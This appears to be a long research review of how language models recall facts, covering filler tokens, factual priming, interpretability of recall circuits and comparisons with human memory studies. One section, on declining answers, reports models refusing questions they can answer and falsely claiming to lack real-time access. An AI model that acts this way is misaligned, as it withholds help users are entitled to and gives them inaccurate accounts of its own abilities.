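For a single answer, however, filler came close to real thinking. Filler raised accuracy to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, while real thinking raised it to 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore produced at least three-quarters of the improvement that real thinking produced over no thinking. The content of the thinking seems to matter more for the range of answers the model can reach in many attempts.

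Filler also helps other recent models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and added dots, numbers or letters before the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the computation account, because a model that processes text from left to right can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

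These questions require addition as well as recall. When the models added two facts incorrectly, the researchers could often still detect both facts in the network's activity, but not their sum. Filler may therefore help in such tasks partly by improving the arithmetic.

Extra computation may not be the whole explanation either. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5 397B solved about 91% of multiplication problems without filler, but almost none when the filler was a list of animals or fruit, because it started writing long replies instead of short answers.

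In one test with a different Qwen model, researchers blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier text. The filler still improved multiplication, even though the model couldn't have used those tokens to work on the question. Nobody has reported the same test for factual recall, so the gain from "Let me think." might also come from something other than extra work on the question.

### Related facts and the tenth king of Nepal

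When Gekhman and colleagues read what the models wrote while thinking, they found few logical steps. The models mostly listed possible answers, planned searches and mentioned related facts. The researchers suspected that these facts made the right answer easier to produce, an effect they call factual priming. The idea comes from spreading activation, a theory in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

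They tested it by turning the thinking into a hint:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a list of facts from each stretch of thinking.
2. Another request removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked the correct answer to the question. It did the same for the answer that the model had actually given, if that was different.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with the remaining facts in the prompt and thinking off. In another version, the list replaced its thinking.

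Both versions did considerably better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the pass@k gain from full thinking. On EntityQuestions, the short list worked as well as the full thinking text.

The filtering in step 3 removed "Birendra was the tenth king" but allowed the list to mention Birendra in another connection. Some lists therefore still contained the correct name, and a model might only have had to recognize it. To check this, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler. Seeing the name therefore probably explains some of the original gain, but not all of it.

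The question about the tenth king of Nepal, from the first section, shows that the remaining cases are hard to classify. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla", but it correctly named Birendra when the prompt included the other facts from its own list of kings. When filler of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king.

Gekhman and colleagues describe the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth. But the list could also let the model derive the answer. A model may have stored that Birendra succeeded Mahendra but not that Birendra was the tenth king. With Mahendra listed as the ninth, it only needs to answer the easier question of who succeeded him.

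Researchers could investigate this by telling the model only that Mahendra was the ninth king, or by giving it all nine names in random order without numbers. If the first hint were enough, the model would probably be working from the succession. If the shuffled names also helped, that would be better evidence for priming. Either way, the list of nine names doesn't include Birendra, so the model still needs something in its weights to name him.

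Unlike this one, most of the questions, such as which label released a musician's record, can't be answered by going through an ordered list. Yet related facts helped with EntityQuestions too. Those facts may still allow an educated guess if the model remembers which label released the musician's other records.

The study therefore doesn't fully separate priming from inference. But both require stored knowledge here, because the model produced the facts itself. A user who types the nine kings into a prompt may be giving the model facts it never learned, whereas when the model writes the list, both the hint and the answer come from its weights. This fits the WikiProfile results, in which thinking recovered far more of the facts that models had encoded than of those they had not.

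### What happens when the model's own facts are wrong

The hints a model writes for itself can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 stretches of thinking per question. They left out stretches that had no facts or had facts they couldn't verify, and compared the rest.

| Questions | Correct answers when all the facts were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
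|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from how hard the questions are. A model that knows little about an obscure musician will tend to make mistakes both in its thinking and in its answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared thinking with and without false facts on the same question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted the two success rates against each other and fitted a straight line. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers interpret as a sign that false facts lower accuracy even when questions are equally hard.

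The remaining effect is less certain than it looks, because random error in the success rates also flattens the line. If false facts did no harm and the underlying rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope would still be about 0.83 if each rate for true facts came from ten examples, and 0.96 if each came from 50. Most questions probably had more than ten examples, so random error may explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. Inserting a false fact into otherwise correct thinking would test the effect more directly.

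Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much a model's accuracy would improve if it used only thinking that contained facts, all of them true. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Doing this for live questions would require a web search to check the facts, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. The researchers suggest rewarding true facts during training instead.

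### A cue with no information in it

The instruction to think step by step is the same for every question, so it can't supply an answer or narrow the options. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added it to the prompts of four models that already think before answering. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly on two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

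| Model | TriviaQA, no thinking | TriviaQA, thinking | TriviaQA, thinking and cue | Natural Questions, no thinking | Natural Questions, thinking | Natural Questions, thinking and cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8 | 91.5 | not tested | 57.0 | 58.1 |

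Thinking made a large difference in two of the three models tested both with and without it. The cue added less than a point on average. It helped in all eight comparisons, but only four gains were statistically significant. Adding "think step by step" to a question about Oasis is therefore unlikely to help much if the model already thinks.

Ma and Hewitt argue that models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts because companies train them to reason about mathematics and code. In support, they report that the cue didn't help with mathematics. Three models did score slightly lower with it, but GPT-5.2's score rose from 90.4% to 91.6%, a larger gain than it made on either set of factual questions.

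Training helped much more than the cue. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to reward GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers, whatever it wrote while thinking. This raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA test questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which was not used in the training. Training the model to imitate its own successful thinking raised accuracy less, to 63.8% and 31.5%. On SimpleQA, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues had also found clear gains on most questions but hardly any on SimpleQA when they trained models to answer without thinking.

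The thinking grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, and didn't look much better. One question was which writer's early works appeared in the collection *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before the training, the model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". Afterwards, it wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" straight away. In this case, the training made the right name come up first but did not teach the model to search its memory more carefully.

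## What happens inside the network when recall fails

To find which part of the computation went wrong when a model gives a wrong answer, researchers alter the network's internal activity partway through and see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses open models with fewer than 10 billion weights and short prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the details may differ in larger models or with longer prompts.

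### How a model completes a fact

Each of a network's layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32) updates every token's hidden state by adding two terms to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The model predicts the next word from the state of the last token. So in "Oasis played their first gig at the", the name of the club has to reach the state of "the", several words after the name of the band.

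In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues looked for the hidden states that matter most to an answer. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs, as *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) explains. In the first, they give the model a normal prompt and save its hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the words that name the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore some of the saved states. If the right answer becomes likely again, those states carried information the model needed. When Meng and colleagues rewrote MLP weights to insert false facts, the edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Because this matched the causal tracing results, they concluded that the MLPs there store facts.

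Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how a fact gets from there to the answer. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many for another model, GPT-J, and blocked parts of the computation. They describe three steps:

1. **Information builds up at the subject.** At the last token of "Iron Man", GPT-2's state came to favor words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Canceling a block of early MLPs removed about 88% of such associations, while canceling attention removed less than 30%.
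2. **The relation reaches the last token.** The relation is the kind of fact the prompt asks for, such as an owner or a birthplace. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
3. **Attention extracts the answer.** In later layers, attention at the last token picks out the requested fact from the subject's state. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60%.

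The extraction step selects the answer from many candidate words. In the ranking of words based on the subject's state, the right answer was only about 1,000th on average, and attention moved it to first place. The researchers detected this kind of extraction in 68% of GPT-2's prompts, so the three steps do not describe every case.

### What newer work has changed

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the delay between the second and third steps in four models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. The experiments moved the last token's state from one prompt to another. A model completing a prompt about the capital of France could answer "French" instead of "Paris" when given the state from a prompt about the language of France. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps succeeded more than 40% of the time from about layer 10. Swaps using the state from a prompt about the capital of Japan, which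 should change the answer to "Tokyo", reached the same success rate only at layer 20.

In the middle layers, the last token's state mostly carries what the prompt asks for rather than the answer. Agarwal checked this by swapping in a state from a prompt about the language of Japan. At the layer where the swap worked best, the models usually still answered "French" and answered "Japanese" at most 11% of the time.

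The models had information about the country from the start, but it was slow to reach the last token, where they produce their answer. When Agarwal swapped the state at the country's own token in the early layers, the answer changed in 90–100% of cases. Swapping the last token's state in those layers changed the answer only about 2% of the time.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, revised the idea that a fact is located in one layer. For 2,000 prompts per model, they searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject's name for the model to answer correctly. On average, this processing was complete by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. But it usually took several layers, and it skipped at least one layer in 79% of Qwen's cases and 33% of Llama's.

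For about 80% of the facts, the researchers also found a second set of layers that could recall the fact, usually a longer set and deeper in the network. They could force the models to use these backup layers, but they don't know whether the models ever do so in normal operation. If they do, a model could still recall a fact despite damage or interference in the layers it usually uses.

### Where a changed question can break the process

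Changing how a prompt names its subject can interfere with how the model builds up information about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 on the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many components that often have a recognizable meaning. One component was active almost only for names the model could state facts about, and another almost only for names it got everything wrong about.

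"Michael Jordan" activated the known-name component, but "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", activated the unknown-name one. When the researchers artificially raised the unknown-name component for a name the model knew, the parts of the network that extract facts gave less weight to the name. A misspelling could therefore block the extraction of a fact even though the model has stored it.

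Reversing a question changes its subject. In "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", the model has to build up information at the club's name, and that information may not include Oasis. Rewording a question can change the relation while keeping the same subject. Agarwal's swaps show that changing the signal for the relation is enough to make a model give a different fact about the same country. Vague wording might similarly lead the model to extract a band that often played at the Boardwalk instead of one that debuted there.

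For obscure subjects, the signal may be weak however the user words the question. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains that a network represents far more features than it has neurons, so many features share neurons. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), this sharing creates noise that can drown out a rare fact. In 16 models, the quality of recall for scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve as models grew and topics became more common in the training text, and the curve explained 60% of the variation. If prompts strengthen or weaken the signal in the same way, they should matter most where the curve is steep, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

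A model can also recall a fact but fail to use it. In the second part of their study, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models until they could give the birth month of every invented person with 100% accuracy. After training on 25,000 examples, the models still could not determine whether a person was born in an even-numbered month unless they wrote down the month first. Some models could also give a full birth date but not the birth year alone.

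Agarwal's results suggest a possible reason. If an answer, such as a month, reaches the last token only in the later layers, few layers remain to use it. Once the model writes the month down, it becomes part of the text, and every layer can use it. Thinking could therefore help the model answer questions of this kind without improving recall.

### Does a fact have a fixed place?

If each fact had a fixed place in the weights, every wording of a question should use the same parts of the network. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each wording of a fact, they identified the neurons in the MLPs that contributed most to the answer. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neurons for wording $i$, the consistency score of the fact is

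$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons that appear in more than one set } \mathcal{N}_i}{\text{number of neurons that appear in any set } \mathcal{N}_i}$$

If three wordings involve 25 different neurons, and four of these appear for more than one wording, the score is 4/25, or 0.16. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off and called facts below it inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, the same 77% of facts were inconsistent under each of three methods of finding the neurons, and their average score was only 0.03.

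The researchers then erased the neurons for one wording and scored how well the erasure worked on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Type of fact | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons behind one wording hardly affected the others. Removing the neurons behind all the wordings raised the score for other wordings to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

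Attention seems to determine which neurons take part in recall. When Chen and colleagues weakened the strongest attention links for one wording, the neurons for that wording became less active, while those for other wordings barely changed. They call their account query localization because the neurons depend on the query (the wording of the question) as well as the fact.

The 77% figure probably overstates how separate the wordings are. Facts classed as consistent still had an average score below 0.2, and the erasures worked poorly even on the wording they targeted, so the methods must miss much of what produces an answer. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to count, since each one helps represent many things.

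Still, the results support the view that the prompt and the weights together produce an answer more than the view that every question reaches a single stored record. They are also compatible with the weights storing the same fact several times, with different wordings reaching different copies.

Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so two prompts that begin with "Oasis" have exactly the same internal state at that name, whatever comes next. The rest of the question can affect only which part of the information built up there reaches the answer, and what the network adds at later tokens.

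Attempts to edit facts show similar limits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examined the editing method that Meng and colleagues used to support their claim about storage. The method could make a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, but the changes carried over much less well to reversed statements and synonyms. The study concludes that such edits alter patterns of word use more than factual knowledge, which is close to the text-prediction account. The failure on reversed statements is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because ordinary training also often teaches a fact in only one direction.

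Hochman and colleagues point out that an edit may work because it interrupts a step that the answer has to pass through. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made, either.

### How training leaves facts unusable

The three steps help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person failed on questions that supplied only the person's name. The model's internal state at the name did not contain the employer, so attention could not extract it from there.

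The researchers varied the training text to find out what puts the information in the right place. The table shows the models' average accuracy on questions about people who had appeared in their training text only in biographies, not in questions.

| Training text for each person | When the models saw questions about the other people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, always in the same order | Afterwards | 9.7% |
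| One biography, with the sentences in random order | Afterwards | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | Afterwards | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies in the same order | Afterwards | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies in random orders | Afterwards | 96.6% |
| One biography, always in the same order | During the main training | 86.6% |

Training the model on each biography with its sentences in several orders helped, but shuffling them once did not. When the details come in a different order each time, only the person's name reliably comes before the employer, so the model learns to link the two directly. The failure persisted with more training on a single version, even in a model with 682 million weights that had gone through the biographies 1,350 times.

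The last row of the table shows that one biography can be enough if the model sees questions about other people at the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test, because the models first learned the answers from the questions and later connected them with the biographies. They recommend that companies include more questions and answers in the main training and rewrite important but rare texts in several ways.

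Later training can also make a model worse at using facts it could use before. Meng and colleagues trained GPT-J further to teach it false facts. It learned them every time, but then got nearly 90% of prompts about related subjects wrong. This was an extreme test, because it forced the model to learn statements that contradicted its earlier training.

After ordinary additional training, much of what looks like forgetting may only be a change in how the model answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before extra training on a specialized subject, but whose answers a strict marking program counted as wrong afterwards. In 77% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right again.

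### Declining an answer the model can give

A model may also say it does not know, or cannot help, and then answer when the user asks again. In a March 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. Outside the chat format, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

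The researchers found components they call "can't answer" features. The chat format itself activated these, so the model declined by default. An unfamiliar name made them more active. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

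These features are only part of the explanation. The researchers often had to change them by unnaturally large amounts to affect the reply, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

A familiar name can also lead a model to answer when it should decline. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined. The mechanism responds to how familiar the subject is, which only roughly indicates whether the model has the particular fact.

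Ferrando and colleagues found much the same in Gemma 2. Raising the unknown-name component made the smaller version, with 2 billion weights, decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing the component from the weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found these components in the model before its chat training, so that training seems to have linked refusals to a signal that already existed.

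How readily a model declines therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it. Google reported that training Gemma 2 on examples of declining improved its scores for factual accuracy. Such training can also make a model decline too often. An earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, declined almost all of the questions about basketball players.

Neither study tested what happens when a user repeats a request, but the mechanism suggests how a second attempt could succeed. When the model was asked about Batkin, some features promoted naming a sport and others promoted an apology, and the model apologized. If two such responses are almost equally likely, sampling can produce either one, so a repeated question may get an answer. Correcting a misspelled name or adding a familiar detail could also help the model recognize the subject, making it less likely to decline.

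The same mechanism can produce false statements about what a model can do. The refusals Ferrando and colleagues counted included replies such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". A model doesn't need real-time information to say where a famous player was born. If it gives this reply about a fact it can state a moment later, the reply is better understood as a stock phrase from training than as a report on its abilities.

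Asking the model directly is not a reliable check either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know.

Models also sometimes say they can't do a task, such as translating a text, and then do it. The cause may be a similar default refusal that some requests fail to suppress. But both studies looked only at questions about named people and things, so it is unknown whether the same features cause these denials.

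## Do cues work on models as they do on people?

People also say that they don't know a name and then produce it a minute later. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have a word on the tip of their tongue about once a week, and that about half the time they find it while still searching. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied such recall failures by controlling what people learn and which cues they receive. Researchers have tried versions of a few of these experiments on language models.

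### Words that people store but can't recall

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded lists of words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words from each category. The students heard the name of each category before its words, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Then they wrote down all the words they could remember, half of them on a sheet with blank lines and half on a sheet that listed the categories.

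The category names raised average recall for all nine lists, although the difference for one of the shortest lists could have been chance. They helped most with the list of 48 words that had one word from each category. Students given the cues recalled about 35 of these words, compared with about 16 for students without them. Both groups had heard the same words without knowing what the test would look like, so they must have stored about the same amount. The students without cues therefore had words in memory that they could not recall.

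A category name also makes guessing easier, since anyone who sees "weapons" might write "bomb". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this with surveys in which people had named examples of each category. On one list, students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without, and their scores were 1.7 words higher. Based on the surveys, guessing would have made only about 0.16 of the extra words correct.

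All the students then took a second test with the category names in front of them. Those who had also been given the names in the first test remembered an average of 21.2 words both times, so repeating the request alone did not raise their total. But the total can stay the same while the individual words change, as also happens with a model's answers when it is asked again. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving tested people on the same list three times in a row, and only about half of the words came up every time.

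Tulving and Pearlstone chose cues over a recognition test because a recognition test gives people the whole answer, and they only have to say whether they have seen it before. Such a test can't show that they stored enough to produce the word themselves. The same objection applies to the multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile.

### The tip of the tongue

In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) read the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students. When students felt sure they knew a word but couldn't produce it, they guessed its first letter and number of syllables. Students searching for "sampan", a kind of boat, thought of words with a similar sound, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with a similar meaning, such as "barge" and "houseboat".

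The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, they later found the word they wanted or recognized it when they heard it. They had guessed the first letter correctly in 57% of those cases. Such partial knowledge suggests that a word can be in memory even when the person can't say it.

But Brown and McNeill collected guesses about missing words only when students felt close to recalling them. A 1974 follow-up, *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, found that people had some correct information even about words they said they didn't know. The book chapter *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* describes newer work by Huebert and colleagues (2023), in which people made more guesses about a missing word when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, but those guesses were no more accurate than the ones they made outside it. The feeling still predicts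 fairly well whether a person will later pick the right word from a list.

Cues also help people find missing words. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, found that words related to the missing one in sound or meaning helped people retrieve it more than unrelated words did. Xia and colleagues' test with definitions and first letters has a similar design, and the cue also helped retrieve many missing words.

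That result only partly matches the human one, because a model's success when given the first letter doesn't show that it had any signal beforehand that the word was near. The components that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 come closest to such a signal, but they respond to how familiar the subject of a question is, not to how near the model is to the answer.

### Cues that match the way a word was learned

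A cue that seems obvious can be useless if the person learned the word in a different context. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, showed students 24 words, such as "BLACK". Some students saw each word alone, and others saw it beside a weakly related word, such as "train". At the test, the researchers gave no cue, the weak cue, or a strong cue, such as "white". In surveys, people had responded with the right word 42% of the time to the strong cues and 1% to the weak ones. The table shows how many of the 24 words students remembered.

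| How students saw the words | No cue at the test | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| With the weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

The weak cue helped only the students who had seen it while learning. The strong cue helped students who had learned the words alone, but it was much less helpful to those who had learned them with a different cue.

In a second experiment, Thomson and Tulving first gave students two lists and tested them with the same weak cues they had studied, so the students learned to rely on those cues. These students remembered 18.3 words per list. When they were suddenly given strong cues instead on the test for a later list, they remembered about 5.5, no more than a group whose cues were taken away. Under the principle the researchers call encoding specificity, a cue works only if the person stored the word in relation to that cue.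 Because the sudden switch might also have confused the students, Thomson and Tulving ran a third experiment with mixed cues, and they report that it supported the principle too.

Language models behave similarly with facts learned in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person, a person's name was a poor cue for their employer, although it seems as natural a cue as "white" is for "black".

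Psychologists have repeatedly found that people can fail to recognize a word they studied and then recall it when given the cue they studied it with. The models studied by Lin, Fu and colleagues did much the same, producing names that they could not pick out of four options.

The causes are probably different in people and models. Thomson and Tulving's students could choose what to pay attention to, and the second experiment was designed to steer that choice. In a model, the order of the text determines what training rewards.

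### Two cues in a row

Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, adapted a test that Tulving and Watkins published in 1975 and compared a model's results directly with theirs. In the original test, people studied each word with another word that was either related in meaning or rhymed with it, such as "cat" with "dog" or "hat". Later they received two new cues for the word, one related in meaning and one rhyming, one after the other.

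Tulving called the probability that a cue brings back a word the cue's valence. Measuring it is complicated because the first cue can affect the second. If "mat" brings "cat" to mind, the person has just thought of the word again and may find it more easily the next time. Tulving and Watkins therefore tested both orders and combined the results. Let $r_X$ be the share of words that cue $X$ brings back when it comes first, $f_{XY}$ the share that neither cue brings back in that order, and $f_{YX}$ the share that neither brings back in the opposite order. The valence of $X$ is then

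$$V_X = r_X \cdot \frac{1 - f}{1 - f_{XY}}, \qquad f = \frac{f_{XY} + f_{YX}}{2}$$

Suppose $X$ brings back 50% of the words when it comes first, and both cues fail for 40% of the words in that order and 44% in the other. Then $f$ is 42% and the valence of $X$ is 48%. The method assumes that a cue changes the memory only if it succeeds. If so, the two failure rates should be equal apart from chance, because they count only words that neither cue brought back.

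Chauvet gave the test to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The test used 16 words, and each conversation listed four of them with their companions before the questions. The table shows the results next to the human results from 1975.

| | People, related companion | Mistral-7B, related companion | People, rhyming companion | Mistral-7B, rhyming companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence of the related cue | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
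| Valence of the rhyming cue | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Both cues work | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Neither cue works | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Cues related in meaning worked about as well on Mistral as on people, while rhyming cues worked far worse. Mistral reads tokens, which represent spelling and not sound, so it may fail to recognize rhymes, and the poor result may have little to do with memory. When Chauvet asked a language model to suggest rhymes for the test, the suggestions were wrong, so Chauvet used a pronouncing dictionary instead.

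The success of the related cues is also hard to interpret, because a model given "dog" may answer "cat" without using the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how many points people could gain by guessing, but Chauvet reports no such check. Many of Mistral's wrong answers were words strongly associated with the cue but not on the list, so what the model had learned in training overrode the list it was given. It would be odd to call this forgetting, since all four words were still in the prompt.

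In people, the two cues tended to succeed on the same words. After studying each word with a related companion word, people recalled 33% of the words with both cues. If the cues had worked independently, the figure would have been about 23% (0.52 × 0.45). This fits the idea of a single stored trace that different cues can retrieve. Mistral recalled only 1% of words with both cues, compared with about 5% expected if they worked independently.

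This is also where the test is least reliable. Chauvet put both cues in the same conversation, so the prompt for the second cue included the model's answer to the first. A wrong answer could lead the model to repeat that word or avoid it, and a right answer might also discourage the model from giving the same word again. The assumption that a failed cue changes nothing therefore doesn't hold. The two failure rates should have been equal, but they differed by 8 points for words with related companions and 17 points for words with rhyming ones.

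With a model, a researcher can easily avoid this problem by saving the conversation as it stands after the list and giving each cue to a separate copy. Nobody can copy a person's memory, which is why Tulving and Watkins needed the correction. Researchers would learn much more from repeating the test this way with more words and a current model than they can from these 16 words and one small model.

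### Longer lists in the prompt

Like Chauvet's, most comparisons of human and model memory are limited because the items to remember are in the prompt. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) used lists of up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar," followed by unrelated text and then the start of a sentence about Paul. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right noun a higher probability than any other noun.

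GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduced several well-known patterns of human memory:

- It did best with facts from the beginning and the end of the list.
- Extra details about a fact, such as that Paul plays his guitar in a garage band, made the fact easier to recall.
- Ten new facts between the list and the question did more harm than meaningless text of similar length, especially if they were about the same people.
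- Repeating the list helped more after a gap than straight away.

Janik argues that models learn these patterns from text, because people write in ways that suit their own memories. In one result with no obvious human counterpart, GPT-J did very badly when the question followed the list almost immediately, but improved when Janik inserted a few repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" between the two.

Newer models do not always show the same patterns. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of 12 words, and it recognized every word regardless of its position in the list. Because the score was perfect, the test could not show an effect of position, but a harder test might.

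Cao and colleagues also tested the fan effect, which is people's tendency to do worse when a cue is connected to many facts. The model read statements that linked made-up objects to made-up places, then judged whether various pairings had been in the list. Each object and place appeared in one to 20 statements. As that number rose from one to 20, the model accepted about the same share of true pairings (97% and 99%), but the share of false pairings it accepted rose from 17% to 53%. In one of the human studies they cite, the share of false pairings that people accepted also rose, from 9% to 22%, as the number of connections went from one to four.

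The errors look human, but a leading theory of human memory does not predict this exact pattern. In the theory, called ACT-R, the strength of the link from cue $j$ to fact $i$ is

$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

where $S$ is the maximum strength and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts connected to the cue. Twenty facts weaken each link by $\ln 20$, or about 3, so people should become less sure of the facts they studied. GPT-4.1 became slightly more sure of them. Its average log-odds for calling a true pairing "old" rose from 6.6 to 8.3, while those for false pairings rose from −4.7 to about 0. Other theories fit better. They treat familiarity as the sum of a statement's similarities to everything a person has studied, so a false pairing of two very familiar items can seem familiar as well.

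The Boardwalk is a cue with many connections because many bands played there. If facts from training behaved the same way, a model would too readily agree that another Manchester band had played its first gig there.

Cao and colleagues contrast human-like errors in recognition with nearly perfect recall. But their perfect scores for studied words also measure recognition, because they are the share of those words that the model judged to be old. The parallel with human false memories is also weaker than they suggest. People who study "bed", "rest" and "dream" often wrongly remember "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted such words 11% of the time, compared with 5% for other unstudied words, and two smaller open models never accepted them.

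Models differ most clearly from people in which information interferes with recall. When people learn one set of pairs and then another in experiments, the new pairs usually disrupt the old ones more than the old disrupt the new. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found the opposite in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers also showed no sign of doubt, unlike those of a person with a word on the tip of the tongue.

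Telling a model to ignore old information hardly helps. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of changing values and had to report the latest. After 100 updates, an instruction to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The models often gave a value from just before the instruction instead of the latest one.

### When one item crowds out the others

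In people, recalling some items from a group can make the others harder to recall (retrieval-induced forgetting). *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Li and Wang, ICML 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5. After the model elaborated on one of several related items in its prompt, its recall of the others fell by 11 percentage points in the version with 7 billion weights and by 25 points in the version with 72 billion.

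A request to list every item by name then recovered 100% of the loss in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. When the same cue came before the elaboration, it recovered only half as much in the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse.

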